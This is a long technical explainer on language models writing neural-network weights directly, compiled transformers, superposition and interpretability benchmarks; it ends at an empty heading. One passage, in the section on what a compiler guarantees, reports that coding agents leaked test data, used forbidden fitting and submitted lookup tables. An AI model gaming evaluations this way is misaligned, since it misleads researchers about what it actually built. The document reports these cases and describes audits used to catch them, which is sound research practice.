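In Qwenputer and LM², a language model hosts a compiled circuit, but a language model can also replace the compiler. In weight-space programming, it receives a description of a task and writes the weights of a separate network, which gets no gradient training. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), the term comes from a blog post by MIT researchers, published on 2 November 2026. In that post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab also report that models can identify and repair existing networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes the identification largely to local arithmetic and familiarity with public datasets.

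### A Breakout player in one reply

One of the post's networks plays a small version of Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play while it destroys bricks. The prompt contains the game's source code and the network's architecture. The input is a 10 × 10 grid with six channels for different kinds of objects, which makes 600 numbers. Two hidden layers of 32 units lead to six outputs, one for each action. Including biases, the number of weights is

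$$600 \times 32 + 32 \;+\; 32 \times 32 + 32 \;+\; 32 \times 6 + 6 = 20{,}486.$$

All the weights start at zero, and the language model sets them in a single reply. It can't run code, test the network or correct it afterwards.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that scored 517. The MIT researchers also trained a network of the same architecture for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it scored only 25. This baseline is probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) cites a tuned PPO network that reached about 679, though possibly under different conditions.

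### Programs compared with weights

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint. Astra's three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To find out whether weaker models lacked a good strategy or just couldn't express it in weights, they also asked each model for a Python program that plays the same game. The table shows average scores over 1,000 plays:

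| Model | Program, Breakout | Program, Seaquest | Program, Asterix | Weights, Breakout | Weights, Seaquest | Weights, Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 31.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 580.2 | 7.9 | 25.1 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7 | 19.4 | 300.8 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 626.1 | 179.9 | 74.1 | 112.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 695.7 | – | 127.0 | 456.9 | 25.5 | 66.2 |

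Every program with a reported score did better than the weights written by the same model. Opus 5, released in July 2026, could already write a strong Breakout program, but its network scored about a twentieth as much. Two months later, Astra's networks scored about two thirds as much as its program on Breakout and half as much on Asterix. On Seaquest, its networks scored far below the 88.9 that the MIT researchers reported for PPO.

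The figures for Opus 5.5 understate what it can do. It ran out of output tokens in two of three Breakout runs and all three Seaquest runs, and these runs count as zero. The one Breakout network it finished scored 336. The program scores come from one program per game, so small differences between models mean little.

### Six hidden units that ignore the bricks

The Breakout network from the MIT post has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of the six track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network doesn't read the bricks, because a player that always returns the ball will eventually hit them.

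The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units are always fully on or fully off. In a PPO network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and none above 9.

Goworek and colleagues tested how closely the network resembles a program by having Opus 5.5 and Astra each translate it back into Python. The two models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The same method recovered the plans of three weaker networks, including their mistakes.

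The results were much worse on a task without an obvious program, recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks, written without access to the images, classified 49.6% of the digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same architecture gives 96.7%. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) explains that writing weights from a full specification is a compilation problem, whereas supervised learning provides only examples.

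### Are the models repeating published work?

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. A model might have memorised a suitable network, or it might have learned general techniques from such work that it now applies to new cases.

The first possibility doesn't fit the results on the mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that Goworek and colleagues made for this test. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the modified versions averaged 515 on both. But the strategy of following the ball is the same in all three versions, so Astra could still have known it beforehand.

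*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* goes further by using 20 unpublished puzzle games. The language model receives a game's source code with some levels removed, and the network has to solve those levels, including when the game draws its objects in unfamiliar colours and shapes. The model either fills in a fixed network of 57,289 weights or designs its own. It may revise its work up to three times after seeing reports of failures. The table shows the percentage of attempts at the withheld levels that succeeded:

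| Model | Fixed network | Own design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43 | 84 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 68 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33 | 74 | 98 |

Memorised solutions can't explain these scores, although the games use familiar ideas such as finding a path through a maze. The fixed networks succeeded in 89% of attempts on easy games but in none on the hardest game, while the Python programs stayed above 95% at every level of difficulty. Changing only a game's appearance lowered the fixed networks' scores by at most eight percentage points.

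The networks that the models designed themselves are again close to programs. Of their weights, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small integers or powers of two. They build logic from arithmetic, for example computing NOT as $1 - \min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), 1)$ and AND as a product. The networks still succeeded less often than Python programs with the same limits on loops and computation, in 79% of attempts compared with 91%. They are also slower, taking at least 5 milliseconds per move on a graphics card, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for an ordinary Python program.

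When a model's first Python program solved less than half of the attempts, so did its first network. This suggests that a model must understand a game well enough to program it before it can write the weights. According to the paper, however, any output format harder than Python could produce the same pattern.

### Small transformers written by Claude

These game networks are not transformers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance (the fewest changes needed to turn one string into another). Claude, working as a coding agent, started with a Python file that defined a small transformer and contained an empty function for setting its weights. It could change the architecture and include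 lookup tables, but it could not train the network or compute answers outside it. After each version, Claude saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples and revised the code, for 30 to 50 rounds in total.

Mehta and colleagues ran each task twice with Opus 5.5. All 26 final networks made no errors on 2,000 new examples. In most runs, the model reached high accuracy early and spent the remaining rounds making the network smaller. The smallest fully accurate networks from Opus 5.5 had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for those from the smaller model Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for those from Haiku 5.5.

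The network for the greatest common divisor uses a subtraction-based version of Euclid's algorithm. It replaces a pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$, which has the same greatest common divisor, until one number is zero:

$$(48, 18) \to (30, 18) \to (12, 18) \to (6, 12) \to (6, 6) \to (0, 6) \to (6, 0)$$

One block of three ReLU units performs a step. Three are enough for non-negative numbers, because

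$$|A-B| = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A), \qquad \min(A,B) = \mathrm{ReLU}(B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A).$$

The network repeats this block 1,000 times. A short calculation can run for all 1,000 steps because further steps leave (6, 0) unchanged. This is exactly enough for numbers up to 999, since the slowest case, 999 and 1, takes 1,000 steps to reach (1, 0). Starting from 2,001 and 1, the network would only reach (1,001, 1). The tests contained numbers of at most three digits, so they could not expose this limit.

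To check that people could understand the networks, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words. New sessions then rebuilt the networks from the descriptions alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks reached 100% accuracy and had, on average, 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Those built without a description had, on average, 2,043 times as many.

Language tasks have no complete algorithm, so Claude wrote rules instead. Its best sentiment classifier looks for 1,515 word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a negation. Three of the four kinds of language classifier did better than always giving the most common answer, but the one for detecting paraphrases did not.

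The objection about published constructions is harder to answer for these transformers than for the unpublished games. The tasks were inspired by a public leaderboard for tiny transformers that add ten-digit numbers, which has a separate category for hand-set weights. Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Giannou and colleagues' paper, maintains it. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes an even earlier example, a transformer for long-hand addition that Ben Newhouse wrote by hand and published with an explanation. The 2,000 test examples are new inputs for the same tasks, so they can't show whether Claude worked out a construction or adapted one it had seen. Mehta and colleagues say that current agents combine known methods and don't invent new computational principles.

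### Tables instead of transformers

Transformers became popular partly because they train well, which is irrelevant if nobody trains the network. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, tested whether other structures suit written weights better. They used 3,530 science questions with four possible answers each, and the language models saw only ten sample questions. The table shows the accuracy of the written networks in percent:

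| Writer | Two-layer transformer | Own design, first version | Own design, after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.3 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6 | 42.7 | 46.2 |

When free to choose, all three models wrote facts as short sentences and converted them into a sparse table with one row per fact. In simplified form, the score of an answer $c$ is

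$$s_c = \max_i\, (k_i \cdot q)(k_i \cdot o_c),$$

where $k_i$ represents the concepts in fact $i$, $q$ those in the question, and $o_c$ those that appear in the answer but not in the question. A fact scores well only if it matches both. For the question of which adaptation helps a bird fly, the fact that hollow bones make birds light gives "hollow bones" a score of 70. The best facts for the other answers score between 13 and 22.

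Each answer depends mainly on one row, so a wrong answer can be traced directly to the fact that caused it. Deleting a row changed only about one other answer in the whole test. When Opus 5.5 wrote the same facts into a transformer, the transformer was less accurate than an ordinary keyword search over the sentences. Ok and Lee suggest that the facts interfered with each other because their keys overlapped. Tracr and ALTA prevent this with one-hot encodings, which need many more dimensions.

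The comparison tests stored facts more than computation, so it doesn't show that a table would be better for multiplication or sorting. Written weights also score far below pretrained ones on these questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pretrained language model, reached 82.1% after fine-tuning.

### What a compiler guarantees

ALTA derives each hidden unit from a rule, so the weights match the program on every permitted input, apart from numerical error. A language model may explain its design, but nothing ensures that the weights match the explanation. Astra's three Breakout networks came from the same prompt and scored between 307 and 550, whereas a compiler would give the same weights each time.

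Someone therefore has to test the network that a language model produces. If it answers 2,000 random examples correctly, its error rate on similar examples is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but this gives no assurance about other kinds of input. When the input range is small, a tester could try every input, such as all 998,001 pairs of numbers from 1 to 999 for the greatest-common-divisor network. Formal methods can also help in some cases. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites a study by Gross (2026) that verified written decision networks using model checking, which examines every reachable state of a system.

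How the weights are written needs checking too. According to *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, an earlier report by Singh on the same kind of transformers found leaked test data, forbidden fitting and solutions that were just lookup tables. In the later experiments, Mehta and colleagues still had no technical way to stop Claude's code from training a network or computing the answers elsewhere. They had a language model audit every version and excluded runs that broke the rules. They also reran the code with altered task data to confirm that the weights stayed the same.

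A compiler can also reject a program it can't translate, as Tracr does with some combinations of selections. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of 42 tasks, language models wrote working control networks without running them but could not distinguish impossible changes to a network from difficult ones.

Numerical error is another problem. Giannou et al. and Turkcan calculate how much error their machines can tolerate and add rounding steps. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, random changes of about one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size reduced the success rate of 18 fixed networks from 51% to 31%. When asked for more robust weights, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, but further training with PPO removed most of these networks' success.

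The compiler guarantees only the translation, so the weights will reproduce any mistake in the program. A person must also write the program in a language such as RASP or ALTA, whereas a language model can start from a game's source code and work out a strategy itself. The two approaches could be combined by having a language model write the RASP or ALTA program and a compiler produce the weights. People would then still have to test the strategy, but not the translation into weights.

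## Compressing a compiled model so that features share dimensions

The one-hot encodings in Tracr and ALTA keep values from interfering with each other, but they make compiled models wide and unlike trained ones. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is anything the network encodes, such as whether a token is the letter x. They can do this if the features' directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

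### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions that are 120° apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A network stores the active features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction.

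| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the other two read −½ instead of 0, and a ReLU can remove these negative values. With two active features, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to ½, an effect called interference, but a threshold of ¼ still identifies both correctly. With all three active, the directions cancel out, and the result is the same as when no feature is active.

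Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. One-hot encodings suit it well because only one of a variable's dimensions is 1 at a time. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis take advantage of this with their circular two-dimensional addresses.

### From 14 dimensions to six

Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to look for such an arrangement in compiled models. They froze all of Tracr's attention and feed-forward weights and trained only a $D \times d$ matrix $W$, where $D$ is the original width of the residual stream and $d$ is the new width. Each row of $W$ is the direction that represents one original feature.

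Whenever a layer writes to the residual stream, $W^\top$ reduces its output from $D$ numbers to $d$. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, $W$ expands the $d$ numbers to $D$ again. All layers share the same $W$. If $x$ is the vector that the uncompressed stream would hold, the layer now receives $WW^\top x$. For the three features above,

$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

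The entries off the diagonal are the interference between pairs of features.

Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs:

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first loss term compares the compressed model's final output, $\hat f_W(x)$, with the original model's, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second compares the two models' outputs at every layer $i$, to encourage the compressed model to follow the same steps as the original. The terms have equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results.

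The first test used the three-line program for the fraction of x tokens. With six dimensions instead of 14, and so only 84 numbers in $W$, the compressed model performed essentially as well as the original. With fewer than six, it performed worse.

Lindner and colleagues then examined $WW^\top$ for a model with eight dimensions. The features that the calculation depends on (whether the token is x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program only needs to distinguish x from other tokens. The position numbers overlapped with each other. The program needs them to select earlier tokens, but no two are ever active together because each token has only one position.

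`is_x` also overlapped with the input feature for the token x. The two contain the same information, although `is_x` is empty until the first feed-forward sub-layer fills it. In a program, one variable often follows from another, and Lindner and colleagues note that earlier work on superposition had not covered features related in this way.

Principal component analysis is a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It did not separate useful features from useless ones the way this compression did, because a token that the program doesn't use can vary as much as one that it uses.

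### Correct outputs from a changed program

The second test was `sort_unique`, Tracr's program for sorting distinct numbers. The original model stores each number's target position as a one-hot variable before moving the number there.

The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, even though the second loss penalises such differences. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the target position, which the compressed model seems to represent as a magnitude in a single dimension instead of as a one-hot vector.

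This is a problem for testing interpretability tools. If a tool correctly reported that the compressed model stores the target position as a magnitude, the answer would be counted as wrong when compared with the original program. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe the result as a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also as an opportunity, since such differences may show which representations networks tend to use.

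LM², by contrast, saves space without superposition, by storing sums instead of the outputs of individual neurons.

### More ANDs than neurons

The matrix $W$ narrows only the residual stream, so the feed-forward sub-layers keep all their neurons (hidden units). A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a task called Universal AND. The network receives $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, and must compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons.

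The construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the inputs, all with weight 1, and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron is then active only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

As an illustration, take 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and connect each neuron to each input with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both input 1 and input 2. Their average output is:

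| Active inputs | Correct answer | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1, 2 and 7 | 1 | 1.1 |

In the third row, about ten of the 100 neurons are also connected to input 7, and each of them outputs 1. The network computes nearly half a million ANDs with one neuron for every fifty ANDs, but this works only when few inputs are active. For example, if input 1 and ten inputs other than 2 are active, the average is about 1, the same as when inputs 1 and 2 are both active.

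Hänni and colleagues prove that for large $m$ and a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, up to a constant factor, are enough to keep every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but with natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is smaller than the number of pairs only above about 400,000 inputs. My illustration needs far fewer neurons because it uses typical errors, whereas the theorem has to cover the worst pair.

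The same approach works when the inputs are themselves in superposition. The network first reads each input from its direction, as in the three-feature example, and the weights for this step merge with those of the neurons. The number of neurons then grows roughly with $\sqrt m$. (The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$ for this case, but the theorem states $\sqrt m$.)

Hänni and colleagues also prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, each AND is approximately a weighted sum of the neurons. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values) may therefore find a feature that the network never uses.

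### Interference over many layers

Small errors can grow exponentially when one layer's output is the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. To imitate a circuit with $L$ layers of $m$ gates, their network needs $2L$ layers whose width grows roughly as $m^{2/3}s^2$, where $s$ is the largest number of values active at once. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of sufficiently sparse inputs.

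A looped model with shared dimensions would face the same problem on every pass. In ALTA, a rule's hidden unit receives 0 if exactly one condition fails. If interference raised this to 0.1, the unit would apply a tenth of the rule's change, and the next pass would start from a state that is no longer one-hot. Giannou and colleagues and Turkcan use rounding steps to remove such small errors, but ALTA's compiled layer does not round its categorical variables.

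### The minimum number of neurons

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how few neurons can compute a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs when the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Their network uses on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and a constant number of layers. It makes no errors as long as at most two inputs are active. (The abstract prints $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$, but the construction needs the larger number.)

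In the simplest case, each AND uses a random set of neurons. Each of its two inputs, when active, sends a 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so the whole set is active only if both inputs are. Another AND may share a few of these neurons and wrongly activate them. Averaging over the set makes these errors small, and a threshold then removes them.

This works well for inputs that appear in few ANDs. If an input appears in more than $m'^{1/4}$ of them (ten for a list of 10,000), too many sets would be partly active at once. For pairs of such inputs, Adler and Shavit assign the random sets to the inputs instead, as Hänni and colleagues do. Pairs of a common input and a rare one need a third method.

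Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons in the construction by about $v2^v\log m$. For ten active inputs, $v2^v$ alone is 10,240.

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound by counting the functions a network must be able to compute. For example, a network might have to rearrange 1,000 features in any order we choose. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(1{,}000!) \approx 8{,}530$ bits. With eight bits per weight, a single square matrix needs at least 33 rows and columns.

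The same reasoning for ANDs gives a minimum of about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, assuming square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight. This minimum holds for any activation function, even if the network makes errors on a fraction of the inputs. Storing features can take far fewer dimensions, as few as $\log m'$, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

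The table leaves out constant factors, and $\tilde O$ also leaves out powers of logarithms:

| Result | Operations | Neurons | Active at once | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | All pairs of $m$ inputs | $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ | Fixed number | Below $\varepsilon$ |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | All pairs of $m$ inputs | $\tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$ | Fixed number | Below $\varepsilon$ |
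| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits | $m$ gates per circuit layer | $\tilde O(m^{2/3}s^2)$ per layer | At most $s$ | Below $\varepsilon$ on nearly all inputs |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | $m'$ chosen ANDs | $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ | At most 2 | None |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | $m'$ chosen ANDs | $\Omega(\sqrt{m'\log m'})$ | 2 | Some wrong inputs allowed |

The neuron counts in the first two rows include only the neurons that compute the ANDs and leave out the large matrix that reads the results. This is why the rows seem to break the lower bound, with very few neurons for about $m^2/2$ ANDs. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition too, so that the next layer can use them directly.

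All of these results are for features that are either 0 or 1. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, Adler and Shavit's construction would need about 20,000 neurons to compute a million ANDs, and the lower bound would be about 4,500.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

A compiler could in principle save more space by letting many small programs share a network, as long as only a few run at once. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) work on a general method for this in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, where they correct an earlier sketch's calculations of how errors spread through several layers.

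*Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a construction in which each circuit uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. It attributes most of the error to signals that leak from active circuits into inactive ones. Spreading a circuit over more neurons makes it less sensitive to these leaks but more likely to overlap with other circuits. One of the construction's developers explains in the comments on a later post, *Rotations in Superposition*, that the error calculation assumes no two circuits share more than one neuron.

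If no two circuits may share more than one neuron, the number of circuits that fit in a layer is limited. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and each circuit uses six. Each circuit then uses 15 of the 4,950 pairs of neurons, and no other circuit may use the same pair, so at most 330 circuits fit. If circuits shared no neurons, only 16 would fit. If each circuit used ten neurons for more redundancy, the maximum would fall from 330 to 110.

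### A toy model that may not compute in superposition

These constructions show what weights can do, but not whether training produces such weights. A trained model by Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to compute in superposition, producing the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its average loss per input was below 0.0833, the loss of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

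In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) attribute this to an unintended effect of the architecture, as they had in a June 2025 forum post. The model stores its 100 inputs in random directions of a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions are not quite perpendicular, with typical dot products of about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each input mixed with a little of the others.

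The model's target output is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $W_E$ is the matrix of random directions, the residual connection contributes $W_E^\top W_E\,x$, and the neurons have to supply the rest:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

The model therefore has a second task, which is to reproduce the mixing matrix $M$. Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this sum and got the same results as with the original model. They could then change $M$ freely:

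- Without $M$, the network did no better than 0.0833 on sparse inputs.
- With random matrices in place of $M$, the loss fell as their entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and rose again beyond that.
- When they removed $M$ after training and continued to train, the loss immediately returned to 0.0833.

The last result rules out that the mixing merely helps training find a better way to compute the ReLUs. The trained neurons also work mostly in the 50 directions in which $M$ is strongest. Bhagat and colleagues then calculated weights from $M$ alone, without training. These beat 0.0833 for a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained model, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained. The 0.0833 figure assumes no mixing, so it is not an exact baseline for the other cases.

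The argument applies to this model and its squared-error loss. One error of 1 and two errors of 0.71 give the same total squared error, but a loss based on the fourth power is twice as large for the single error. Ignoring half of the functions would then be worse relative to making smaller errors on all of them, and training might find a different solution.

### A dense circuit found by training

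In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on Universal AND, which requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The standard version had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. Because most pairs have no active inputs, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally as groups.

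The networks learned the task, but with a different circuit from that of Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron reads every input, and its weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs:

| Group | Weights for the pair | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both active |
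|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B − C + D) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other combinations of the four groups give other logical functions, so the network can use the same neurons for all of them. The remaining inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

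Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is proportional to $s^2/d$, where $s$ is the number of active inputs and $d$ is the number of neurons. The sparse construction's variance falls only as $1/\sqrt d$, so the dense circuit has less noise when there are enough neurons and few active inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. One solution added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4.

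Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own, training still spread every AND over all of them. A compiler that assigns one neuron to each rule therefore produces weights that differ from learned ones, even when there are enough neurons for every rule. However, Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found sets of neurons dedicated to individual outputs in small trained networks.

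### Training a network to keep its program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that Lindner and colleagues' projection leaves the model's structure unchanged, including components that are entirely zero. To make compiled models more realistic, they instead train a new transformer from scratch and force it to follow the compiled program.

The method compares the two models under interventions. For example, the three-line program should return [1, ½, ⅓, ½] for the input "xacx". Replacing the output of the sub-layer that computes `is_x` with its output for "aaaa" makes the compiled model output zeros. The same replacement in the corresponding sub-layer of the new model must have the same effect, so training penalises any difference between the two models' outputs.

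This method, interchange intervention training, never intervenes on the new model's heads that correspond to nothing in the program, so those heads may end up doing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues add a loss that penalizes wrong outputs when such a head's activations are replaced with those from another input. A third loss penalizes wrong outputs when there are no interventions.

InterpBench contains 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. Its models have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas Tracr's usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until each model passed every intervention test on a separate set of inputs.

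Without the additional loss, components outside the program often affected the output. With it, these components had little effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced the components' activations with those from other inputs or with averages. Setting the activations to zero still changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues consider this kind of test unreliable but acknowledge that the result may mean the known circuits are not entirely accurate.

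### How realistic the trained versions are

For the three-line program, Tracr's weights were mostly zero, while the new model's were distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained transformer. Gupta and colleagues also applied ACDC, which finds the relevant parts of a network by intervening on its connections, to models for 11 tasks. They removed the parts it marked as irrelevant and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for ordinary trained models correlated more strongly with those for the InterpBench models than with those for the Tracr models.

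The choice of test model can change which tool looks better. In an earlier comparison on a few tasks, some from Tracr, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts of a model to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$). InterpBench's larger number of models may explain part of this difference.

The training method may also have put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage in the comparison. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. Even so, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a gradient-based tool, did about as well as ACDC.

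InterpBench controls which heads and feed-forward sub-layers perform the computation, but not how features are arranged inside them. Each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use the benchmark to test sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for separating overlapping features. They suggest training future models to perform many tasks at once and matching the program's variables to individual subspaces instead of whole heads.

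## How many layers and dimensions a program needs

A compiled model proves that its size is sufficient for a task, since anyone can run it and check. Proving that a smaller model would fail takes a lower bound, which is a proof that no choice of weights of a given size works. Giannou and colleagues used nine layers to execute SUBLEQ, for example, but Turkcan later fitted SUBLEQ and 21 other instructions into eight, without proving that eight is the minimum.

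### Sizes of the constructions

Many of these models store a few layers and run them many times, so the table lists both the number of layers stored and the number run. Width means the size of the residual stream, except where an entry gives the number of hidden units in the feed-forward sub-layer.

| Construction | Computes | Layers stored | Layers executed | Width | Values to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
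| Tracr's three-line program | Fraction of x tokens | 2 | 2 | 14 | Averages |
| ALTA, sequential parity with relative positions | Parity of $n$ bits | 1 | $n$ | 8 (7 hidden units) | 0 and 1 |
| ALTA, Sum + Modulo | Parity with up to 20 ones | 1 | 1 | 8 (31 hidden units) | Averages 0.0024 apart |
| ALTA, addition | Sum of two $N$-digit numbers | 1 | $N+2$ as reported | 884 hidden units | 0 and 1 |
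| ALTA, SCAN | Commands to actions | 1 | Up to 512 | Under 2,000 hidden units | 0 and 1 |
| ALTA, SUBLEQ | Any program that fits | 1 | 3 per instruction | Order of $V^3$ hidden units for $V$ memory values | 0 and 1 |
| Giannou and colleagues, SUBLEQ | Any program that fits | 9 | 9 per instruction | 105 for 1,024 columns and 8 bits | −1 and 1, rounded every pass |
| Giannou and colleagues, FLEQ | Matrix programs | 13 | 13 per instruction | Grows with the list of functions | Real numbers, with growing errors |
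| Loom | Compiled C programs | 8 | 8 per instruction | 155 for 1,024 columns and 8 bits | −1 and 1, rounded every pass |
| Looped ReLU network | SUBLEQ without attention | 23 | 184 per 8-bit instruction | The whole state | 0 and 1 |
| Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, Dijkstra | Shortest paths | 17 | About 70,000 for 64 nodes | Independent of the graph | Dot products 0.00005 apart |
| Percepta's interpreter | WebAssembly programs | 7 | Up to 35 per instruction | 36 | Scores that grow with the square of the address |
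| Li and Wang's queue machine | Any Turing machine | 1 | 1 per token | Fixed | A fixed number of bits |

A program with a small number in one column usually has a large number in another. ALTA's SUBLEQ interpreter stores only one layer, but that layer is extremely wide. The queue machine stays small no matter how much memory it uses, but reading that memory is slow.

### What sets the depth

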